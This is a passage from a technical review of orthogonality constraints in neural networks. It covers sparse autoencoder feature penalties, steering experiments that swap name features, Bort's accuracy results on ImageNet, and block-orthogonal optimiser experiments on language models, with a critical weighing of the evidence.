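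The penalty reduced overlap further with each increase in λ. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, did not differ significantly among the four models. Miller and colleagues conclude that features don't become nearly orthogonal unless training pushes them to. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sparsity alone produces approximately orthogonal features, but it measures angles using fᵀSg, where S = (DDᵀ)⁻¹, instead of the dot product f · g. If all the features have the same length under this measure, their mean squared cosine equals the Welch minimum for any dictionary, so the two findings don't conflict.

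### What the interference theorem guarantees

Miller and colleagues also prove that changing one feature's strength shifts the reading of another in proportion to the dot product of their directions. They assume that an activation is a sum of unit-length feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, and that the model reads each strength by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Raising feature j by δ then changes the reading of feature k by δ(f_k · f_j), where f_j and f_k are the two features' directions. With three directions 120 degrees apart, raising one feature by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each.

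Let Y be the output probabilities if the change affected only feature j, and Ŷ the probabilities the model actually produces. Averaged over all features j, the theorem says

E‖Y − Ŷ‖² ≤ ½a² E‖(DᵀD − I)z‖² + ½a²δ²(N − 1)μ.

In this formula, z is the list of feature strengths, a is the largest singular value of the matrix that turns strengths into output scores, and μ is the mean squared cosine. The first term on the right covers interference from before the change, and the second covers the interference the change adds.

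The guarantee is weak for a dictionary of realistic size. By the Welch bound, (N − 1)μ is at least N/n − 1, which is 27.4 for this autoencoder. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is at most 2, so the theorem is informative only if aδ is below about 0.4. Miller and colleagues tested the theorem on a toy problem with 12 features in 8 dimensions and values of μ from 0.071 to 0.855. Less overlap reduced the mismatch, but the bounds were not tight.

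The assumption that each feature is read through its own direction also fails in trained autoencoders, because an encoder can learn to compensate for overlap. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average cosine of only 0.57 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. The cosine tended to be lower for features with close neighbours, as one would expect if the encoder were avoiding interference. Bort's use of the transpose had the same weakness. The theorem is a reason to try the penalty, but evidence that the penalty works has to come from experiments.

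### Swapping one name for another

For the main experiment, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that correspond to male first names. They took 30 word problems about men, inserted each of the 12 names, and swapped that name's feature for each of the other 11, which gave 3,960 tests. Each swap turned off the old feature wherever it was active and added the new one at a fixed strength. An ideal swap would change the name in the model's solution without changing the reasoning.

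All four models dropped the old name almost every time. The new name appeared in 62.2 per cent of solutions with no penalty and 74.9 per cent with the strictest penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly.

Miller and colleagues also measured how much of the original solution survived, as the share of its tokens that appeared in the same order in the new one. To look for side effects inside the model, they compared how often each feature was active in the two solutions, using a divergence that is zero when the frequencies match. They repeated the tests with animals and locations. In the table, the first number is for no penalty and the second for λ = 10⁻⁴:

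| Concept | New word appears | Original text kept (higher is better) | Divergence in features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 62.2% → 74.9% | 0.763 → 0.773 | 0.222 → 0.214 |
| Animals | 90.6% → 93.4% | 0.761 → 0.819 | 0.259 → 0.246 |
| Locations | low throughout | 0.898 → 0.894 | 0.236 → 0.182 |

The low figures for locations are partly due to the problems, whose solutions often don't mention where the story takes place.

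The evidence for fewer side effects is weaker than the evidence for successful insertion. For first names, the two intermediate penalties did worse than no penalty on both measures of side effects. With λ = 10⁻⁵, for example, only 73.0% of the original text remained. Each value of λ had only one autoencoder, so the error bars show variation between test examples, not between training runs.

A second experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from Meta, and an autoencoder with 14,336 features. The new name again appeared more often as the penalty increased. Without the penalty, this model often kept the old name after a swap, but it did so significantly less often under the two strictest penalties. The main result is therefore less likely to be an accident of one model or training run.

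Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the name of the person in a word problem does not affect the answer. Correct arithmetic after swapping the name feature is therefore weak evidence that the effects of different features are isolated. A harder test would swap a feature that represents a quantity and check whether the answer changes to match while the rest of the solution stays the same.

### Separating the closest neighbours

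A penalty on the squared cosines of all pairs can miss the kind of overlap that matters most. For four unit vectors in a plane, the lowest possible mean squared cosine is 1/3, the Welch minimum. Four vectors spaced 45 degrees apart reach this minimum, and so do two copies each of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The penalty is therefore the same for both sets, although the second consists entirely of duplicates.

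Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*OrtSAE*, 2025) instead penalise each feature's similarity to its closest neighbour. At every training step, they divide the features into random groups, find the highest cosine between each feature and the others in its group, square it and average the results. In the plane, this gives 1 for the duplicates and 0.5 for the evenly spaced vectors. The groups have a fixed size, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of features, not its square.

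Orthogonality is meant to prevent two faults that the usual training for sparse activations can cause. In feature absorption, a general feature such as "starts with E" does not activate on "elephant" because a more specific feature activates instead. In feature composition, independent properties such as "red" and "square" merge into one feature for red squares.

A small example shows why sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose the activation for "elephant" is (3, 4), where the first axis stands for "starts with E" and the second for everything specific to elephants. Separate features along the axes have strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) reproduces the activation with a strength of 5, so the sparsity penalty is lower whether it counts active features or adds up their strengths. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *C²R*.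 The merged feature has a cosine of 0.6 with "starts with E", and Korznikov and colleagues' penalty discourages that overlap.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their penalty made the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour 2.7 times lower than in a standard autoencoder, close to the level of random directions. With about 70 features active per token, absorption fell by 65 per cent and composition by 15 per cent, and the autoencoder found 9 per cent more distinct features. It explained slightly less of the variance in the model's activations. It did 6 per cent better on a task that removes misleading correlations from a classifier, but other practical tests showed no clear change.

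Jin and colleagues object that this penalty addresses absorption only indirectly, because absorption depends on when features are active and the penalty acts on their directions. Their own method also acts on activations. It pairs each feature with its closest neighbour by decoder angle, then penalises how the pair shares activations across a batch, more heavily the more closely their directions align. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in two examples. If one feature handles both, the norm of its activations over the batch is √2, about 1.41. If a different feature handles each example, the two norms add up to 2. Minimising the sum of norms therefore favours a single consistent feature. Minimising the sum of the strengths would not, because that sum is 2 in both cases.

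Orthogonality can also misrepresent the model. If a language model stores "dog" and "wolf" in similar directions, a dictionary that forces those directions to be orthogonal describes the model less accurately. For this reason, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) relaxes the requirement. Its autoencoder chooses one feature, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and chooses the next to explain what remains. This encourages orthogonality between features at different levels of a hierarchy, such as a general category and its details, but allows features within a level to overlap.

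*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead penalises the dot product between one feature's encoder vector and another's decoder vector. This dot product is a closer measure of interference, because it equals how much adding the second feature changes the encoder's reading of the first. The paper applies the penalty only to the most general features and reports that it greatly reduced the number of features that are never active. By contrast, the strictest penalty of Miller and colleagues left about a third fewer features in use than no penalty did.

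### Changing a feature and understanding it

Miller and colleagues tested separately whether the penalty made features easier to interpret. A language model wrote a short description of each feature from text that activated it, then tried to pick which of five snippets best matched the description. It succeeded 37 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and the differences between penalties were not significant. Korznikov and colleagues likewise found that automated interpretability scores were about the same with and without their penalty.

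This is unsurprising, because the penalties act on the geometry of the features, not their meaning. Each name that Miller and colleagues swapped kept the same feature number at every value of λ, which suggests the penalty rearranged existing concepts without creating clearer ones.

One of their examples shows that the result of a successful intervention can still be hard to predict. They replaced the feature for "Mike" with one whose automatic description was "Aquarium capacity or fish population size". The model still calculated the correct answer, 624, but it renamed the character Aquaman, which few people would have predicted from that description. The feature apparently responds to the prefix "aqua", and the description reflects the mathematical problems in which the prefix usually appeared.

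The lower absorption and composition in Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders are better evidence that understanding has improved. A feature that responds to every word starting with E is easier to describe correctly than one with arbitrary exceptions. Automated scores may not reflect this, because a description based on examples that activate a feature can fit those examples without mentioning the words that should activate it but don't.

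Near-orthogonality might also help by leaving fewer possible explanations of the same activation. Miller and colleagues restate a theorem that if no two features have a cosine larger in size than μ_max, and an activation is a sum of K features, no other combination of K or fewer features produces it as long as

K < ½(1 + 1/μ_max).

With 20 active features, every cosine would have to be below 1/39, or about 0.026. The Welch bound doesn't rule this out for 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, since it only requires the largest cosine to be at least about 0.020. But among that many random directions, some pairs would have a cosine of about 0.13, and at that value the theorem covers only four active features. Real dictionaries are therefore unlikely to meet the condition, even with a strong penalty.

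The theorem also assumes a given dictionary, but different training runs can produce different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched the features of separately trained autoencoders and found many with no close counterpart, although these were often interpretable too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that features of large autoencoders often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. An orthogonality penalty might make dictionaries more consistent, which could be tested by training several autoencoders with the same penalty and different random seeds.

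## What do the constraints cost in accuracy?

Constraining the weights can improve accuracy, even though it leaves training with fewer matrices to choose from. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, Bort raised top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network ranks the correct label first, in all 11 main comparisons. Hu and colleagues later ran much larger and better controlled experiments on language models. Controlling the lengths of the rows improved the models, but also requiring the rows to be orthogonal gave no reliable benefit, and clearly harmed the models when applied to whole matrices.

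### What a matrix gives up

An unconstrained n × n matrix has n² free parameters. An orthogonal one must satisfy n(n + 1)/2 equations, which leaves n(n − 1)/2 free parameters. For n = 1,024, that is 523,776 out of 1,048,576, or just under half. A wide matrix loses a smaller share, since making m rows of length n orthonormal removes a fraction (m + 1)/(2n) of the free parameters. Requiring only that each row have unit norm adds one equation per row, which removes about 0.1 per cent of the free parameters in a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix.

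Some constraints on a network's weights don't reduce the set of functions it can compute. Unit-norm rows in a ReLU network are one example, as long as the next layer's weights are free. If a ReLU neuron's weights and bias are all multiplied by 5, its output is also multiplied by 5, and the next layer can undo this by dividing its weights for that neuron by 5.

Restricting the angles between rows is different. Consider the function

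ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The function's graph bends along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0, which meet at 45 degrees. Each ReLU neuron produces one bend, along a line perpendicular to its weights. A layer of two neurons with orthogonal weights has perpendicular bends, so it can't compute this function.

Extra neurons solve the problem when the constraint applies to the columns. If the original rows are scaled down until the largest singular value is at most 1, adding n more rows is always enough to make the columns orthonormal, and the next layer can give the added neurons zero weight. In the example, four neurons instead of two would be enough. The column constraint therefore mainly increases the width needed rather than reducing capacity, at least for one hidden layer followed by an unconstrained one.

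### Bort's capacity proposition

Zhang and colleagues prove that their constraint does not reduce what one simple model can compute. The model has two layers, a single output and no nonlinearity:

h(x) = vᵀWx.

Their proof starts from any unconstrained pair v₀ and W₀ and uses the singular value decomposition W₀ = UΣVᵀ. It then defines

W₁ = Vᵀ and v₁ = ΣᵀUᵀv₀.

Multiplying out gives v₁ᵀW₁x = v₀ᵀUΣVᵀx = v₀ᵀW₀x, so the new pair computes the same function as the old one. It also satisfies W₁ᵀW₁ = VVᵀ = I. For example, if W₀ has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) and v₀ = (1, 1), the model computes 3x₁ + x₂. Replacing W₀ with the identity and v₀ with (3, 1) moves all the scaling into the second layer and gives the same result.

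However, the replacement may have a different shape, since W₀ is m × n and W₁ is n × n. If the original hidden layer had more neurons than inputs, adding rows of zeros to W₁ restores the original shape. If it had fewer, the constrained model needs more hidden neurons than the original, because an m × n matrix with m < n cannot have orthonormal columns.

The proposition is also little help in judging how much constraining W reduces accuracy, because this model hardly depends on W. It can only compute functions of the form u · x for some vector u. If W is any matrix with orthonormal columns, setting v = Wu gives vᵀW = uᵀWᵀW = uᵀ. A random W of this kind, left fixed during training, would therefore do as well as a learned one.

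Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have covered only the simplest case, without activation functions, and have not completed a general proof. They also cite an older theorem that two-layer networks with random hidden neurons can approximate any continuous function. But that theorem allows as many neurons as the approximation needs, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a network of fixed size loses under the constraints.

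### Accuracy with and without Bort

The table gives the 2022–23 top-1 accuracies on ImageNet. The last column gives the weight-decay coefficient without Bort and then with it. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the network's top five predictions, also rose in every case except ResNet50 with LAMB, where it fell from 94.53 to 94.37 per cent.

| Network and optimiser | Without Bort | With Bort | Gain | Weight decay |
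|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, SGD | 73.13% | 73.36% | 0.23 | 0.00005, 0.00002 |
| VGG16, AdamW | 64.66% | 69.75% | 5.09 | 0.00002 in both |
| ResNet50, SGD | 76.57% | 77.60% | 1.03 | 0.00002 in both |
| ResNet50, AdamW | 76.91% | 77.61% | 0.70 | 0.00002 in both |
| ResNet50, LAMB | 79.72% | 79.90% | 0.18 | 0.02, 0.002 |
| DeiT-S, AdamW | 79.79% | 80.41% | 0.62 | 0.05, 0.005 |
| Swin-S, AdamW | 82.63% | 82.71% | 0.08 | 0.05, 0.005 |

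Bort's largest gain was on VGG16, where the baseline was weak. The network reached only 64.66 per cent with AdamW, compared with 73.13 per cent with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Bort recovered some of this difference, but switching to SGD improved accuracy more. Changing the optimiser also helped more on ResNet50, where switching from SGD to the LAMB recipe added about three points and Bort added one.

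In four of the seven comparisons, the two networks also had different weight decay. The ordinary DeiT-S used a coefficient of 0.05 and the Bort version used 0.005. Lowering it makes sense because weight decay pulls singular values towards 0, while Bort pulls them towards 1. But the comparisons don't include an ordinary DeiT-S with a coefficient of 0.005, so the gain of 0.62 points could come from the weaker decay alone. Bort has an extra setting, λ, which ranges from 0.00002 to 0.05 across the recipes. If Zhang and colleagues searched for good values, Bort had more chances to do well than the baseline.

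Different weight decay can't explain the three largest gains, because the coefficients were the same in those comparisons. The two ResNet50 results with SGD and AdamW are the best evidence that Bort helps, since their baselines are also reasonable. But Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so it is hard to tell how much results vary by chance. A gain of 0.08 points is 40 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and could easily be luck. A gain of 1.03 points is about 500 images, which is less likely to be luck.

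The gains on small networks were larger:

| Network | Dataset | Without Bort | With Bort |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 79.01% | 88.85% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 57.35% | 62.24% |
| Five-layer network | MNIST | 98.42% | 99.25% |
| Five-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 66.67% | 72.75% |

Every network here used a weight decay of 0.01, which is 200 to 500 times as strong as in the SGD recipes for ImageNet. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that strong weight decay tends to make networks collapse, whereas Bort is stable over a range of λ. Bort may therefore have improved the small networks by protecting their weights from too much decay, which a lower coefficient would also have done. All four baseline accuracies are low for these datasets. The B-cos networks of Böhle and colleagues reached about 93 per cent on CIFAR-10, although with a deeper design.

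Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to orthogonality, which they say filters out redundant parameters. They did not train a network while controlling only the row lengths, so their results can't separate the effect of row lengths from that of the angles between rows. Row lengths can affect training even in ResNet50, where batch normalisation cancels their effect on predictions.

### Rows of controlled length, with and without right angles

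Hu and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two effects. They trained language models with 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters, mostly on C4, a large collection of web text. Each run used up to 198 billion tokens. Their OrthMuon optimiser keeps the directions of the rows orthonormal within blocks of d and gives each row a learned length.

When d = 1, no rows have to be orthogonal to each other, and the layer can still represent any matrix that has no all-zero rows. Raising d to 8 or 32 adds only the orthogonality constraint, and the layer still uses unit-norm directions, learned lengths and the same optimiser. Comparing d = 1 with a larger d therefore shows the effect of orthogonality, and comparing ordinary Muon with d = 1 shows the effect of treating each row's length and direction separately.

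The table gives the final loss on held-out text, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary Muon | d = 1 | d = 8 | d = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 14.4 billion | 2.475 | 2.462 | 2.463 | 2.467 |
| 360 million | 55.4 billion | 2.372 | 2.356 | 2.358 | 2.360 |
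| 1.3 billion | 50.9 billion | 2.197 | 2.184 | – | 2.186 |
| 3.1 billion | 125.4 billion | 2.036 | 2.024 | – | 2.025 |

These differences are small, so Hu and colleagues count them in milli-loss, or thousandths of a unit of loss. A rise of 5 milli-loss means the model gives the correct token about 0.5 per cent less probability, as a geometric average. In the smallest model, d = 32 was worse than d = 1 for every seed, by 5.2 milli-loss in the shorter training runs and 3.7 in the longer ones. They estimate that making up the difference would take 5 to 6 per cent more training. The results for d = 8 and d = 1 were too close to tell apart. In the longer runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.3 milli-loss from d = 8.

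In the smallest model's shorter runs, controlling only row lengths (d = 1) beat ordinary Muon by 13 milli-loss. Adding orthogonality (d = 32) reduced that gain to about 8. Without the d = 1 runs, orthogonality would have seemed to help, because d = 32 still beat ordinary Muon. Zhang and colleagues compared only a network with the whole constraint and one with none of it.

Hu and colleagues also trained the smallest model under the strict unit-norm constraint, with rows fixed at norm 1 and no learned lengths. It reached a loss of 2.468, beating ordinary Muon by about 7 milli-loss. Learned lengths added another 6, for a total gain of 13. Weight normalisation can represent the same matrices as fixed-norm rows with learned lengths, but it gained only 5.5 milli-loss over Muon, so how the constraint is enforced also matters. Hu and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit of fixed norms may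 come from how far each step effectively turns the weights, as other recent work has argued.

### Orthogonality across a whole matrix

Larger blocks reduced accuracy much more. In the 360-million-parameter model, every constrained row has 1,024 entries, so the largest possible block size is 1,024. The table's second column shows the share of each matrix's degrees of freedom that the right angles remove. It is calculated from the number of right angles and assumes that row lengths are left free.

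| Block size d | Freedom removed | Loss after 14.4 billion tokens | Difference from d = 1, in milli-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.462 | – |
| 8 | 0.3% | 2.463 | +0.8 |
| 32 | 1.5% | 2.467 | +5.2 |
| 128 | 6.2% | 2.481 | +19 |
| 256 | 12.5% | 2.499 | +37 |
| 1,024 | 50% | 2.617 | +155 |

The loss rises by roughly 0.003 for each per cent of freedom the constraints remove. At d = 1,024, the model gives the correct token about 14 per cent less probability on average than at d = 1. Doubling the training data lowered the d = 1,024 model's loss only to 2.552, still much higher than the loss at d = 1 with the original amount of data.

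The penalty for d = 32 fell from 5.2 milli-loss in the smallest model to 1.9 and then 0.8 in the larger ones, and the last figure is within the margin of error. The penalty fell at least partly because the constraint is weaker in larger models. Their rows are longer, so a block of 32 removes only about 0.6 per cent of the freedom in the largest model.

The constraint evidently makes good weights harder to find, as well as limiting what the model can represent. Hu and colleagues also tried the version of OrthMuon that mixes the rows of each block, using a learned symmetric matrix so that the block can represent any matrix with independent rows. At d = 32, this closed the gap with d = 1. At d = 1,024, it cut the penalty from 155 to 84 milli-loss, so about half remained even though the model could represent nearly everything that an unconstrained one could. Other ways of restoring the same freedom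 worked less well.

The mixing matrices did help in one place, the queries and keys, which are the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which. When Hu and colleagues used the matrices only there, loss was 4.6 milli-loss lower than with d = 1 in the smallest model and 0.7 lower in the largest. Mixing makes the weights non-orthogonal, so these gains aren't evidence for orthogonal weights.

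One reason for the lack of benefit may be that the rows already hardly overlapped. In trained models with d = 1, the average absolute cosine between nearby rows was 0.030, compared with 0.025 for random directions. A few rows could still be near-duplicates, but the low average makes Zhang and colleagues' idea that orthogonality helps by removing redundancy unlikely to hold, at least in language models. Orthogonality did make the singular values within a block more equal, which people often expect to help training, but the loss was higher.

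The results were similar in other settings. In a 130-million-parameter image generator, d = 1 improved image quality, and using blocks of 64 rows in the queries and keys did not improve it further. After fine-tuning on common-sense questions, the largest models with d above 1 were within 0.4 points of the d = 1 model in accuracy. Manifold Muon, which enforces orthogonality by a different algorithm, did worse than d = 1 at every block size.

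All of these are hard constraints. Hu and colleagues did not test soft penalties such as Bort's, and they cite an earlier study of recurrent networks in which soft orthogonality outperformed exact orthogonality. A soft penalty lets the weights deviate where that lowers the loss, so it may raise the loss by much less than 155 milli-loss. It might even improve accuracy, because in a wide layer Bort also pushes every row towards norm 1. A direct test would be to compare Bort with a penalty on the row norms alone, which keeps only the diagonal entries of WWᵀ − I.

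### Five earlier reports of gains

Several earlier papers had reported that orthogonality improves language models. Hu and colleagues re-examined five methods and concluded that each gain came from something else:

| Method | What it makes orthogonal | New result |
|---|---|---|
| POET | transformations of fixed random weights | lead over AdamW falls from 31 to 9 milli-loss with more precise storage and reverses with longer training |
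| Pion | transformations that update the weights | trails AdamW by 15 milli-loss, or by 95 with more precise storage |
| Yoshihara's assignment | columns, with different rules for different layers | neither rule beats d = 1 in the layers it was meant for |
| StelLA | two factors of a fine-tuning update | unit norms add 2.1 points of accuracy; orthogonality then changes it by −0.09 |
| PSOFT | a transformation used in fine-tuning | 80.55% with orthogonality, 81.07% with unit-norm rows only |

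POET and Pion were compared with a weakened AdamW baseline, whose weights their published code stores in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. The format keeps only two or three significant digits, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Storing those weights in 32 bits lowered the baseline's loss by 80 to 150 milli-loss, more than either method's reported advantage. POET also did well mainly in short runs. In a separate implementation, its loss was 370 milli-loss lower than AdamW's after 0.6 billion tokens but 19 higher after 30 billion.

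StelLA provides the cleanest comparison of the five, because it tests unconstrained, unit-norm and orthonormal factors in otherwise identical runs. The conclusion about PSOFT is weaker, because the method's ranking depends on the learning rate and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. POET and Pion don't require the rows of the final weight matrix to be orthogonal, so their failures are weak evidence about constraints like Bort's. Each comparison for those two methods also uses a single run.

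### A gain in GPT-2

Yoshihara trained GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. The loss was 3.3855 with no constraint and 3.3679 with orthonormal columns in every attention layer and every MLP (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately). The loss was lowest, at 3.3544, when the attention columns were orthonormal and the MLP columns were orthogonal but could have any length.

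The gain of 18 milli-loss from orthonormal columns may not contradict the large penalties that Hu and colleagues found for whole matrices, because part of the gain may come from fixing the column norms rather than from orthogonality. The comparison is between a fully constrained network and an unconstrained one, and Hu and colleagues gained 13 milli-loss from d = 1 alone. It lacks a control network with columns of norm 1 at any angle, which would separate the two effects.

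Yoshihara also used the same settings for every version, and cautions that the gap between the two constrained versions needs to be confirmed with more seeds and larger models. Settings can matter a lot. When Hu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the weaker rule, their models' loss fell by 63 milli-loss, twice the largest difference in Yoshihara's results. But their models were larger than Yoshihara's, and they applied the weaker rule to blocks of 32 rows instead of whole matrices. It remains unexplained why whole-matrix orthogonality helped in one case and did so much harm in the other.

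Neither study tests whether orthogonality makes networks easier to interpret. Hu and colleagues report losses, accuracy, image quality and the geometry of the weights, while Yoshihara tracks losses and singular values. A researcher might accept a somewhat higher loss for a network that is easier to understand, but these results are not enough to judge whether that trade is worthwhile.

### A trade-off that researchers have measured

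Researchers have measured both the accuracy and the interpretability of models with sparse weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

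They measured capability by the loss on ordinary code. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, then counted the connections in the remaining network, or circuit. Small circuits are easier for a person to trace. The circuit for the quotation mark task had 12 parts and 9 connections.

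At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, so the same loss can be reached with smaller circuits. When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and an ordinary one with the same loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar capability.

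Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for understanding, so they also analyzed three circuits by hand. One circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They correctly predicted that very long lists would dilute this signal and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Tests of Bort have not produced a comparable prediction.

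Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program that picks out such tokens. They then restored the weight only on the tokens the program selected. If the program describes the weight well, this should undo at least three quarters of the effect of zeroing it, while restoring the weight only on the other tokens should undo no more than a quarter. The program also had to select no more than half of all tokens.

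On new text, 15.0 per cent of the non-zero weights in one of the models from Gao and colleagues passed the test reliably. In a second pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6 per cent passed in the sparse version and 1.5 per cent in the ordinary one. That pair gives the fairest comparison, although Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not match the two models for capability. The test shows when a weight matters but not what it computes, and most weights failed it even in the sparse models.

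Sparse weights also avoid the rotation problem that affects Bort, because blending neurons usually destroys the zeros in their weights.

Zhang, Hu and Yoshihara report no equivalent curve. Zhang and colleagues report saliency scores with and without Bort, but when they vary λ they report only accuracy. The closest equivalents instead concern the exponent B in the networks of Böhle and colleagues and the penalty that Miller and colleagues put on the features of a sparse autoencoder.
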